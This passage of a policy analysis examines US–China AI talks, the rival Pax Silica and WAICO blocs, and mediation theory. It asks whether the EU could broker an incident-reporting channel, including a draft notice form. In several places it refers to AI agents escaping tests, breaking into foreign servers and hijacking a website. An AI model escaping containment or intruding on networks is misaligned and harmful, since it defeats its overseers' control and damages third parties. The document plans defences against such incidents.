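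In Shenzhen, Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He added that they had not discussed what the minimum was. Bessent described a firmer result, an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But in the same interview he said at one point that it covered "any military decisions" and at another that it covered only a "major military operation". A drone that picks out and destroys a single truck on its own would break the first version but not the second.

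"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", which the leaders used in Lima. An officer who approves a long list of targets that a machine drew up in seconds is involved, but hardly in control. Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, American diplomats in Geneva were still opposing binding rules on autonomous weapons. Bessent's account may well be accurate, but until the two governments publish an agreed text, it is hard to say what either would have to stop doing.

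The US and Chinese governments had promised another session of their AI dialogue for November. As of 17 November they had not announced a separate date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen may have been that session, or officials may still have to hold a longer one.

### How an incident channel would work

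Suppose an agent from an American lab escapes during a test and gets into the servers of a Chinese cloud company. If the channel worked well, something like this would happen:

1. The lab notices and tells a US agency.
2. The agency decides that the incident is serious and sends a message to its Chinese counterpart with the time, the systems affected and technical traces that identify the agent.
3. The Chinese office confirms that it has received the message and passes the traces to the cloud company and to others at risk.
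4. The two offices stay in touch until someone has contained the agent, and may later share what caused the escape.

Without the message, the Chinese engineers would see only an intrusion from American computers, which looks much like the work of an intelligence service. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one side could misread a technical event as an attack because the two governments have no shared criteria for giving notice or shared understanding of how to respond. The message alone would not prove that the intrusion was not an attack, because an attacking government could send the same one. The technical traces are therefore the most valuable part of the message, since the Chinese engineers can check them against their own records.

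The two governments have not said who will staff the channel, which incidents they must report or what happens after an alert. Which incidents to report is probably the hardest of these to agree on. If the threshold is low, the offices will exchange dozens of trivial notices and stop reading them carefully, but if it covers only serious damage, even the break-in at Hugging Face might not have qualified. Staffing is easier to agree on, but economic officials have led the talks, and the channel will need technical staff who can act on a warning at any hour.

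The channel also depends on what each government knows. Victims do not always notice an intrusion, as Anthropic's cases showed, and if the lab does not report it, its government has nothing to pass on. Open-weight models make this worse, because criminals in a third country could run a copy of a Chinese model without the developer or either government knowing.

LaRoche draws examples from the Cold War. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they promised to notify each other at once of any nuclear accident that risked a detonation, and in 1988 they opened permanently staffed centres that exchange standard messages. As described so far, the AI channel is at about the 1963 stage, with a connection but no published rules for using it.

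In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel that either side could ignore during a quarrel would fail when it was most needed. A duty to confirm receipt of messages within, say, an hour would be a modest way to reduce this risk, because neither side would have to admit fault. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting by sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could delay even that.

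The arrangement does not include other countries. If a Chinese AI agent broke into a hospital's network in Rotterdam, the published statements would not oblige Beijing to tell the Dutch government, or Washington to pass on a warning it received. OpenAI's agents have reportedly already hijacked a German website, so European governments have good reason to ask for copies of the alerts that concern them.

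### The rival groupings

While they talk to each other, both governments are also recruiting other countries. Neither has joined the other's group.

| | Pax Silica | World AI Cooperation Organization |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | The United States | China |
| Start | Launched in Washington on 12 December 2025 | Proposed in July 2025, with a founding agreement signed in Shanghai in July 2026 |
| Main purpose | Secure supplies of minerals, chips, energy and AI among partners | Cooperation on AI development and governance, with an emphasis on poorer countries |
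| Members | Fifteen countries before the EU joined | 29 countries signed the agreement |
| EU participation | The EU itself, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Sweden | None |

Representatives of Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Britain took part in the launch of Pax Silica, according to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed soon afterwards, and India followed in February. Jacob Helberg, the American under-secretary of state and the group's main architect, said that no existing forum was built to manage the AI economy. According to Startmag's *All about Pax Silica*, he prefers "innovation sovereignty" to the "digital sovereignty" of the UN's Global Digital Compact, which he thinks could lead to "synchronized mediocrity".

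Europeans were slow to join Pax Silica, and the EU attended the launch as a guest. Sources disagree on whether the Netherlands signed at the start. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* lists it among the first signatories, but Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* reported early in 2026 that it had not signed. The second account fits better with the Dutch government joining in June. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, written before then, argued that Washington preferred to deal with key European countries one by one, beginning with the Netherlands because of ASML. The source for Sweden's membership is official remarks at the signing of a US–Swedish technology deal, reprinted in *Pax Silica*.

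The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU on 25 June 2026, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). By then, the American export order had kept Anthropic's newest models offline for almost two weeks. The Commission spoke of secure supply chains and new opportunities for European business. Signing may have looked like a way to make future cut-offs less likely, but the declaration did not guarantee Europeans access to any model.

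By November the US administration planned to turn Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact, which members were due to endorse in San Francisco on the 15th. EU countries objected to vague definitions, to the term "superintelligence" and to the risk to their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). A government that signs a pact without precise definitions, which the AI Act has, cannot tell what it has promised. Washington could later cite such a promise to oppose an AI Act investigation or to ask for tighter controls on exports to China. It is unclear whether the Americans changed the text enough to satisfy the EU countries.

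China's organisation has so far posed less of a dilemma for Europeans. The Commission said on 23 October that it had received no formal invitation, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026). The member states have not yet had to disagree about it in public, but an invitation to a government that wants Chinese investment could change that.

### Is there room for anyone else?

Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026 and plan a fourth meeting within days. Governments that talk this often do not need an intermediary, and both leaders seem to like being seen as the two who matter. The trade consultations also let them negotiate over AI together with tariffs, chips and soya beans, on which no outsider can make offers for them. If they agree on a form for incident reports, other countries may have to adopt it.

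But direct contact has rarely gone beyond a first step. The talks of 2023 led to one meeting in Geneva, and the channel of September 2026 still had no published rules two months later. Before the Washington summit, Allison expected at best a working group, a hotline or a framework for more talks, and the summit produced almost exactly that. The German Marshall Fund said recent dealings between the two countries had yielded "little other than frustration", but argued that they should still build channels for when the risks become harder to ignore.

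Bilateral arrangements also break easily. In August 2022 Beijing suspended military and climate talks with Washington because the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. An agreement from the mid-2010s not to hack each other has lost whatever force it had, according to Elly Rostoum in the CEPA collection. A technical group with members from several countries might survive such a quarrel better, because neither government would appear to give in to the other by attending.

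How much room this leaves for outside proposals depends on why the talks stall. If officials cannot agree on a threshold because each side distrusts the other's drafts, a draft from elsewhere could help. If they stall because Washington will not discuss chips and Beijing will not discuss open models unless chips are included, better drafting by a third country would change very little. The meeting in Miami may give some indication of which it is. If Trump and Xi name the offices that will run the channel and say what they must report, the two governments are managing the easier part without help. If they only announce for a third time that the dialogue will continue, an outside proposal would be more useful, provided both governments want the channel to work.

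## Could the EU mediate between the United States and China?

The EU could plausibly help the United States and China agree on rules for their incident channel by carrying messages or drafting technical text, provided neither government objected. But it has little to offer or threaten that would change either government's mind, and hardly anyone has suggested that it mediate.

### What mediators do

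Zartman and Touval (1985), in *International Mediation*, drew on eight cases, from Soviet mediation between India and Pakistan to the work of the Red Cross, and described three roles:

- A communicator carries messages between governments that cannot talk directly, and helps each of them offer a concession without looking weak.
- A formulator drafts proposals, often by redefining the dispute so that the two sides have something to trade.
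- A manipulator changes what the parties stand to gain or lose, for example by offering money or threatening to support one side.

Algeria mostly played the first two roles between the United States and Iran in 1980 and 1981. Iranian revolutionaries had taken American diplomats hostage, and Washington had frozen Iranian assets. With Algerian help, the two governments agreed to exchange the hostages for the assets and to set up a procedure for settling other claims. The Americans accepted Algeria because its diplomats could reach people close to Ayatollah Khomeini, not because they thought it impartial. The Algerian government's own motive was to win goodwill in Washington, which was supporting its rival Morocco.

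Zartman and Touval argue that a government deciding whether to accept a mediator usually considers whether the mediator can bring about a result it wants, and how a refusal would affect its relationship with the mediator. Being close to one side can even help a mediator who can "deliver" that side, meaning get it to make concessions. Pakistan accepted Soviet mediation in 1966 partly because Moscow was close enough to India to bring it into an agreement.

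Mediators also need leverage, which can come from the parties' own need for a solution, from the mediator's ability to shift its support between them, or from side payments such as aid. The parties' own need mattered most in the eight cases. A mediator can make the parties more aware of that need but cannot create it, so timing is important.

Zartman (2000), in *Ripeness*, calls a conflict ripe for negotiation when both sides believe they are in a "mutually hurting stalemate", a painful deadlock that neither can escape by escalating, and both sense that a negotiated way out exists. A recent or narrowly avoided catastrophe can bring this on. The parties themselves must recognize the deadlock, even if outsiders think it has been obvious for years. The American diplomat Chester Crocker spent much of the 1980s trying to get Cuban troops out of Angola and South African troops out of Namibia, and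 succeeded only after heavy fighting in 1987 and 1988 had ended in a draw. Ripeness does not guarantee success, because someone still has to act on the opportunity.

### Would anyone believe a neutral mediator?

Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, used a mathematical model to argue that a neutral mediator will not be believed when performing one common task, which is warning one side to make a concession because the other is determined to fight. Many diplomats assume that a mediator should be neutral.

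In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent word to Argentina's rulers that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but the Argentines did not believe it. Haig sympathised with Britain and would have had reason to give the warning even if it were false. In 1999, when NATO appeared to be preparing a ground attack, a Russian envoy went to Belgrade and the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, gave way. Kydd thinks the envoy's warning was credible because Russia was on Serbia's side, though another scholar disputes that explanation.

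A mediator who favours neither side and only wants peace has a problem similar to Haig's. Suppose, using the values from the paper's illustrations, that countries A and B are dividing 100 points, of which A now holds 60 and B holds 40. In a conflict, A could expect to get 40 points and B 60, before subtracting each side's losses from fighting. A's losses would be 30 points. B's would be somewhere between 0 and 40, and only B knows the exact figure. If it is below 20, B would rather fight than accept the present division, so A has to decide how much to offer.

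The mediator has investigated and is 60% confident that B's cost is above 20, in which case B would not fight over the present division. The mediator can tell A this or claim the opposite.

| What the mediator tells A | Points that A then offers B | Risk of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| B probably won't fight (the truth) | 50 | 20% |
| B probably will fight (a lie) | About 58 | About 3% |

There is a 40% chance that B's cost is below 20. In half of those cases, its cost is below 10 and B will still fight if A offers 50 points, which gives the 20%. B would fight in far fewer cases if A offered more.

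A mediator who cares only about avoiding conflict will therefore lie. A can work this out, so it ignores the warning even when the warning is true. A will believe the mediator only if the mediator also wants A to keep its points. In this example, if a conflict would harm the mediator as much as it harms A, the mediator must care about A's share at least 78% as much as A does.

If European officials told Beijing that Washington would abandon the incident channel unless China agreed to report more, Chinese officials would suspect them of wanting an agreement on any terms, or of helping an ally. They might be more convincing if they warned Washington that Beijing was about to walk away. So if Kydd is right, the EU would be best placed to win concessions from its own ally, the United States, and only if the Trump administration saw it as a friend on AI.

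There are good replies to this argument. The model covers only one of a mediator's tasks, as Kydd stresses, and governments can read a draft form without trusting whoever wrote it. The answer also depends on the task. *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd 2006) found that a mediator trying to build trust does badly if it favours one party or if it cares only about cooperation. It needs a moderate position of its own on the issue. A mediator that wants to keep a reputation for honesty can overcome a limited amount of bias or indifference, which matters for the EU because it will have to deal with both governments again.

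*International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias* (Beber 2012) argues that biased mediators are relatively ineffective. It also argues that the third parties most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to become mediators. If so, past cases are a poor sample, because they leave out many third parties that might have done better.

This research doesn't settle whether a mediator's bias helps in general, but it suggests that the EU should choose work in which both sides can check what it tells them. Technical work on incidents fits that description better than advice about the other side's intentions.

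### Does the EU meet the conditions?

The EU's best qualification as a mediator is its experience regulating AI. The AI Act and its code of practice already cover testing and incident reports, so European officials could bring a draft based on working procedures. Even García Herrero, who doubts that Europe has much influence, writes in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026) that Europe has the most complete regulatory toolkit.

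The EU also has working links with both governments. The Commission has held high-level talks on digital policy with China since 2020, and it announced a new dialogue with the United States in the spring of 2026, according to The Star's *US envoy warns EU won't win AI race 'bringing others down'* (2026). The EU's motive for mediating would be easy to understand, because an escaped agent from either country could damage European networks. Zartman and Touval call this a defensive interest. A mediator with such an interest arouses less suspicion than one that claims to have no interest of its own.

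The EU's alliance with Washington does not disqualify it as a mediator, as the Soviet example shows. But the EU cannot secure American cooperation, as the cut-off of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed. Beijing may therefore see the EU as a mediator that favours the United States but has no leverage over it. American officials do not want Europe to act as a go-between either. Dawn's *Envoy warns EU to side with US in 'AI war' with China* (2026) reports that the US ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, said that same June that Europe should side with the United States in its "AI war" with China.

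Trade disputes strain the EU's relations with both countries. In April, Puzder told Europeans to "stop punishing the companies" that could supply them with AI hardware. China retaliated against EU tariffs on its electric cars with measures against European brandy, as The Star's *‘Elephants trampling on global trade’* (2025) describes. Either government could make its cooperation on AI conditional on a trade concession from the EU.

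The Commission's job as a regulator creates a more specific conflict. It may soon open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. If its officials learned of an American lab's accident while mediating, they would find it hard to ignore when they returned to enforcing the AI Act, and the lab's lawyers would warn Washington of this. The EU would need to keep mediation well apart from enforcement, perhaps by leaving the talks to its diplomatic service or a member state. But that would also keep the AI Office's technical staff at a distance, and they are a large part of what the EU has to offer.

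An EU foreign policy position needs the agreement of all 27 governments, so divisions among them limit what a European mediator could promise. Calcara says European countries' positions on China are a barrier to AI cooperation even with the United States. Europe's lack of frontier labs is less of an obstacle to carrying messages, but it means neither power needs much from a European developer.

Whether the time is right for mediation depends on the subject. A slowdown of frontier development does not look ripe for it, because neither government believes it is stuck. Both expect to gain from the race, so they have little reason to look for a way out. García Herrero argues that China is narrowing the gap in models and adding electricity supply much faster than the United States, so a slowdown now would limit its progress just as its advantages were growing. American models' share of the traffic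 on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many different models, fell from about 70% to about 30% in a year. But American labs still dominate the expensive end of the market, and Trump says he wants AI "exactly where it is".

Accidents are a riper subject for mediation. The summer's break-ins did little damage but showed what a worse incident could look like, and Washington and Beijing have both accepted the idea of an incident channel. They may therefore see a way out, though the problem has not yet hurt them much. That is enough for modest technical talks, but probably not enough to make either side offer major concessions for an agreement.

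### Who has proposed it?

The closest thing to a proposal came in July 2025 from Judit Bayer, a Hungarian law professor. In *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025), she wants the EU to lead the founding of a Global AI Treaty Organisation with the single aim of preventing a catastrophe caused by AI. Both states and companies would be members, but governments could veto the basic ethical standards. The organisation would monitor the most advanced AI development, set basic safety requirements and respond to crises.

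Bayer proposes leaving human rights out of the agreement so that governments with opposing values could join. A mediator might well suggest this, but it is awkward for the EU, whose treaties require it to promote human rights in its foreign policy. Bayer replies that preventing a catastrophe still fits the EU's human-centred approach.

For enforcement, Bayer proposes a central register of the most capable APIs, the connections through which other software uses an AI model. Providers would accept the organisation's conditions, and those that broke them could lose access. This might work for a model that runs on its developer's servers, but it would do much less about an open-weight model that someone has downloaded and runs privately. Founding an organisation is also a bigger task than mediation, and the United States and China are both already building groups of their own.

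Others have proposed only closer ties between Europe and China. Charles Michel, a former president of the European Council, called for frameworks in which the two could exchange views and reduce risks, according to China Daily's *Collaboration seen as key to shaping the future of AI* (2026). Jens Eskelund, a European business representative in China, argued for shared technical standards in Beijing Review's *Why EU-China Must Team Up on AI Governance* (2026). Both articles appeared in Chinese state media, and neither man suggested including the United States. Von der Leyen has offered to bring the frontier labs together, which is different from mediating between governments.

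García Herrero is the clearest doubter, writing that Europe has "no seat at the AI table" and that "rules without leverage are not governance". The first point is correct for the Trump–Xi summits. The second is too strong when applied to mediation, because a communicator or formulator can work with much less leverage than a regulator. But it is a fair reason not to expect the EU to bring about a slowdown that neither president wants.

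### The Iran nuclear agreement

The EU's best-known success as an intermediary began without the United States. In October 2003, after the discovery of secret nuclear sites in Iran, the foreign ministers of France, Germany and Britain flew to Tehran. Javier Solana, then the EU's foreign policy chief, joined the effort the following year. Iran suspended uranium enrichment for a time, but the arrangement collapsed in 2005 and 2006, partly because only Washington could offer Iran certain things, such as an end to American sanctions.

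The United States, China and Russia then joined the three European governments. Solana and his successors, Catherine Ashton and Federica Mogherini, coordinated the group and spoke for it in the talks. A small European team under the German diplomat Helga Schmid helped the negotiators put together the final text of July 2015, about 159 pages with its annexes. Iran agreed, among other things, to keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium for 15 years in return for sanctions relief.

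The EU also put pressure on Iran by ending its purchases of Iranian oil in July 2012. It had been buying about a fifth of Iran's oil exports. The EU carried messages, drafted text and changed incentives, but it did none of this alone. American sanctions did more damage because they also threatened foreign banks and companies that traded with Iran. Oman hosted the secret talks between American and Iranian officials that prepared an interim deal in 2013. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency checked Iran's compliance, and Russia took most of Iran's enriched uranium.

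In May 2018 Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear agreement. The EU tried to protect companies that traded with Iran, but most large ones left because they could not risk losing the American market. In 2025 Britain, France and Germany themselves triggered the return of UN sanctions, accusing Iran of breaking its commitments. The EU had helped write the agreement but could not keep the United States in it, and the same could happen with an agreement on AI.

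The comparison with AI fails in other ways too. In the Iran talks, the Europeans belonged to a group of powers, including the United States and China, that all wanted limits on a weaker country, so they were not really between the two sides. On AI, the United States and China are the opposing sides, and nobody can put either under the kind of pressure that Iran felt. Inspectors can weigh uranium and seal machines, but they have no equally reliable way to find out how a lab trains a model or uses it internally.

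### Serbia and Kosovo

The EU was more clearly a third party in its talks with Serbia and Kosovo. Kosovo declared independence from Serbia in 2008, but Serbia and five EU member states (Cyprus, Greece, Romania, Slovakia and Spain) do not recognise it. In September 2010 the UN General Assembly welcomed the EU's offer to facilitate a dialogue, which began in Brussels in March 2011.

The diplomats started with practical matters, such as copies of birth and land records, customs stamps and university diplomas. In February 2012 they found a way for Kosovo to attend regional meetings. An asterisk on its nameplate would lead to a footnote saying that the name did not prejudge positions on its status. Each government could then tell its voters that it had conceded nothing. This is an example of a formulator's work, and the same approach might help with the quarrel over whether Washington and Beijing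 are discussing "AI" or "super intelligence".

Ashton began bringing the prime ministers of Serbia and Kosovo together in October 2012, and they reached an agreement in April 2013 after ten rounds of talks. Serbian police and courts in northern Kosovo would become part of Kosovo's system, and towns with a Serb majority would form an association with its own powers. Neither government would block the other's progress towards EU membership.

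The EU's most important contribution was the prospect of EU membership. Three days after the agreement, the Commission recommended opening accession talks with Serbia, and Kosovo soon began negotiating a trade and cooperation agreement with the EU. The EU also relied on NATO troops, who kept the peace in Kosovo, and on the United States, which had more influence than it did over Kosovo's leaders.

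The EU's leverage weakened as membership looked more distant. Ten years after the agreement, the association of Serb towns still did not exist. In 2023 the EU produced a new plan for normal relations, and the Serbian president accepted it verbally but refused to sign it. Violence in the north that September killed a Kosovo police officer and several Serb gunmen.

On AI, the EU can offer the United States and China no reward comparable to membership. Access to its market matters to American and Chinese companies, but they already have most of it, and taking it away would hurt Europeans too. Serbia and Kosovo were also small neighbours for whom relations with Brussels were close to a top priority, which is hardly true of the United States or China.

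The precedent is more encouraging about whether a divided EU can mediate. The EU mediated for years although its members disagreed about whether one of the parties was a country, because they agreed on a procedure and left that question open. The 27 governments might likewise support technical talks on AI incidents without first agreeing on a policy towards China.

### Who else could do it?

Britain has put itself forward most openly as a mediator. On 22 September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly that the UK wanted to be an "honest broker" and would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek global principles and standards for AI. He called Britain America's closest ally and mentioned its cooperation with China, India and Brazil, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*. But he also announced an AI defence partnership with the United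 States, according to *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026).

On 30 November the British plan was named the Manchester Compact. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center of 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026) reports that it would call for people to be able to intervene in AI systems, incident reporting and independent safety checks. The government wants an international agreement before it passes a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That spares British companies from rules that others might not follow, but it also means Britain would be asking for safeguards it has not yet put into its own law.

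The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, so it suits the purpose better than the G7. In September its members agreed on American-led principles that favour existing regulators and rules that address demonstrated rather than hypothetical harms, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). The British will have to persuade the same governments to go further within a year. The obstacles include American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and the tight timetable, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report.

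Britain's technical standing also depends partly on the goodwill of AI companies. Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model from the British testing institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The EU can legally demand access to models on its market, which Britain cannot yet do.

| Candidate | What it could contribute | Main weakness |
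|---|---|---|
| EU | Working rules on incidents and a legal right to information | It regulates and may fine the companies involved |
| UK | The G20 presidency and an experienced testing institute | Its very close security ties to Washington |
| Switzerland | A trusted meeting place and the 2027 AI summit | Little leverage |
| Singapore | Good relations with both powers and experience of leading joint tests | A small state that cannot afford to anger either |
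| United Nations | Membership that includes everyone, and a scientific panel | The US government opposed the panel |

Switzerland and Singapore look like the best hosts for talks. The Swiss have represented American interests in Iran since 1980, and American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2025 to lower their tariffs on each other. Singapore hosted Trump's first meeting with the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, in 2018. It has joined Pax Silica and the September Call, so it is not strictly neutral, but its government has long avoided choosing between the two powers. The UN could give an agreement wide legitimacy once Washington and Beijing had accepted it, but it is badly placed to start the talks while the Trump administration distrusts its AI bodies.

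These candidates could work together. Britain could put incident reporting on the G20's agenda, Switzerland could host the talks, and the AI Office could supply a draft.

### A form for incident notices

A shared form for incident notices is about the smallest useful thing a mediator could work on. The example below, including the two governments' positions, is invented.

A European diplomat acting as a communicator would ask each government in private which incidents it would report and what it would never disclose. American officials might report an escaped agent but not the software flaw it used. Chinese officials might do the same but refuse to take responsibility for open-weight models that strangers had downloaded. The diplomat would pass on only what each side had cleared, and might discover that both would report an agent still active in the other's networks, though neither wanted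 to say so first. The EU could do this, but the two governments already talk directly, so a messenger would add little unless a quarrel had interrupted those talks.

A formulator would turn the answers into a draft. The notice could contain:

1. the time of discovery, and whether the agent is still active
2. the affected networks in the receiving country
3. technical traces that help engineers to recognise the agent
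4. a contact who answers at any hour
5. a sentence stating that the notice admits no fault

Deciding when a government has to send a notice is harder. The draft could set two deadlines instead of choosing between a low threshold and a high one. A government would have to send a notice within, say, six hours if an agent was still active in the other country, and would report lesser cases in a summary every three months.

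European officials would have to avoid copying the five-day reporting deadline from their own code of practice. Five days may be soon enough for a regulator, but an escaped AI agent could reach many more systems in that time.

They could leave the name of the technology vague, as the diplomats did with Kosovo's asterisk, by writing "automated agent" instead of "AI" or "super intelligence". The threshold for sending a notice would have to be precise, because a duty officer has to know whether to send one, and both governments have to read the wording the same way.

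As a manipulator, the EU would have only small rewards to offer. The Commission could accept the same form as a company's first report under the code of practice, which would save the labs some duplicate work. It could also share alerts from European networks with governments that used the form. But if Beijing asked for looser chip controls in return, only Washington could loosen most of them. The Dutch government could offer to license more of ASML's machines, but the United States would probably object, and other member states might too.

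The labs would also want a promise that the Commission would not use the notices against them. The Commission could agree not to treat a notice as proof of a violation, but it could hardly promise to ignore a serious danger that the AI Act requires it to address. Sending the notices to a separate technical office would reduce the problem but not fully solve it.

The EU therefore looks reasonably capable as a formulator here but weak as a manipulator. It could also publish a draft without an invitation, though it would need the Council's approval to commit itself to the text. American and Chinese officials could borrow from the draft without admitting that they had needed help, although this would not strictly be mediation.

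### Coalitions and technical talks

The governments behind the September Call could build a coalition without permission from the United States or China by adopting the form among themselves and exchanging notices. If about thirty countries used the form, American and Chinese companies operating there would become familiar with it, and the American and Chinese governments might find it easier to adopt than to invent another. The coalition's members would also have a better chance of getting copies of American and Chinese alerts if they asked together.

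A coalition without the United States and China would have no promises from the two governments whose companies build most frontier models. It can also look like a bloc. Beijing might see it as effectively an American club, while Washington might see an attempt to spread European regulation. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that countries between the two powers need some capacity of their own but should not cut off valuable partnerships. A coalition built around a practical form, open to anyone, fits that advice better than one built around a slowdown that both presidents reject.

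Technical talks would require less of Washington and Beijing than mediation, because they would only have to let their experts attend, not accept the EU as a go-between. American and Chinese engineers could use the draft form to work through a hypothetical escape with colleagues from the AI Office and Singapore's institute. Within a day they would find out whether the traces were useful, whether the contacts answered and whether six hours was realistic. The engineers could not commit their governments to anything, and even a brief rise in tension between Washington and Beijing could stop them from attending. But the dialogue between Serbia and Kosovo also began with technical matters, such as birth records and customs stamps, before the prime ministers became involved.

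The weeks before the Geneva summit in June 2027 would be a good time for such an exercise, with the Swiss as hosts. The organisers should include a case in which the agent passes through a server in the EU. Otherwise the Americans and Chinese might agree on a form that works for the two of them but has no section for notifying anyone else.
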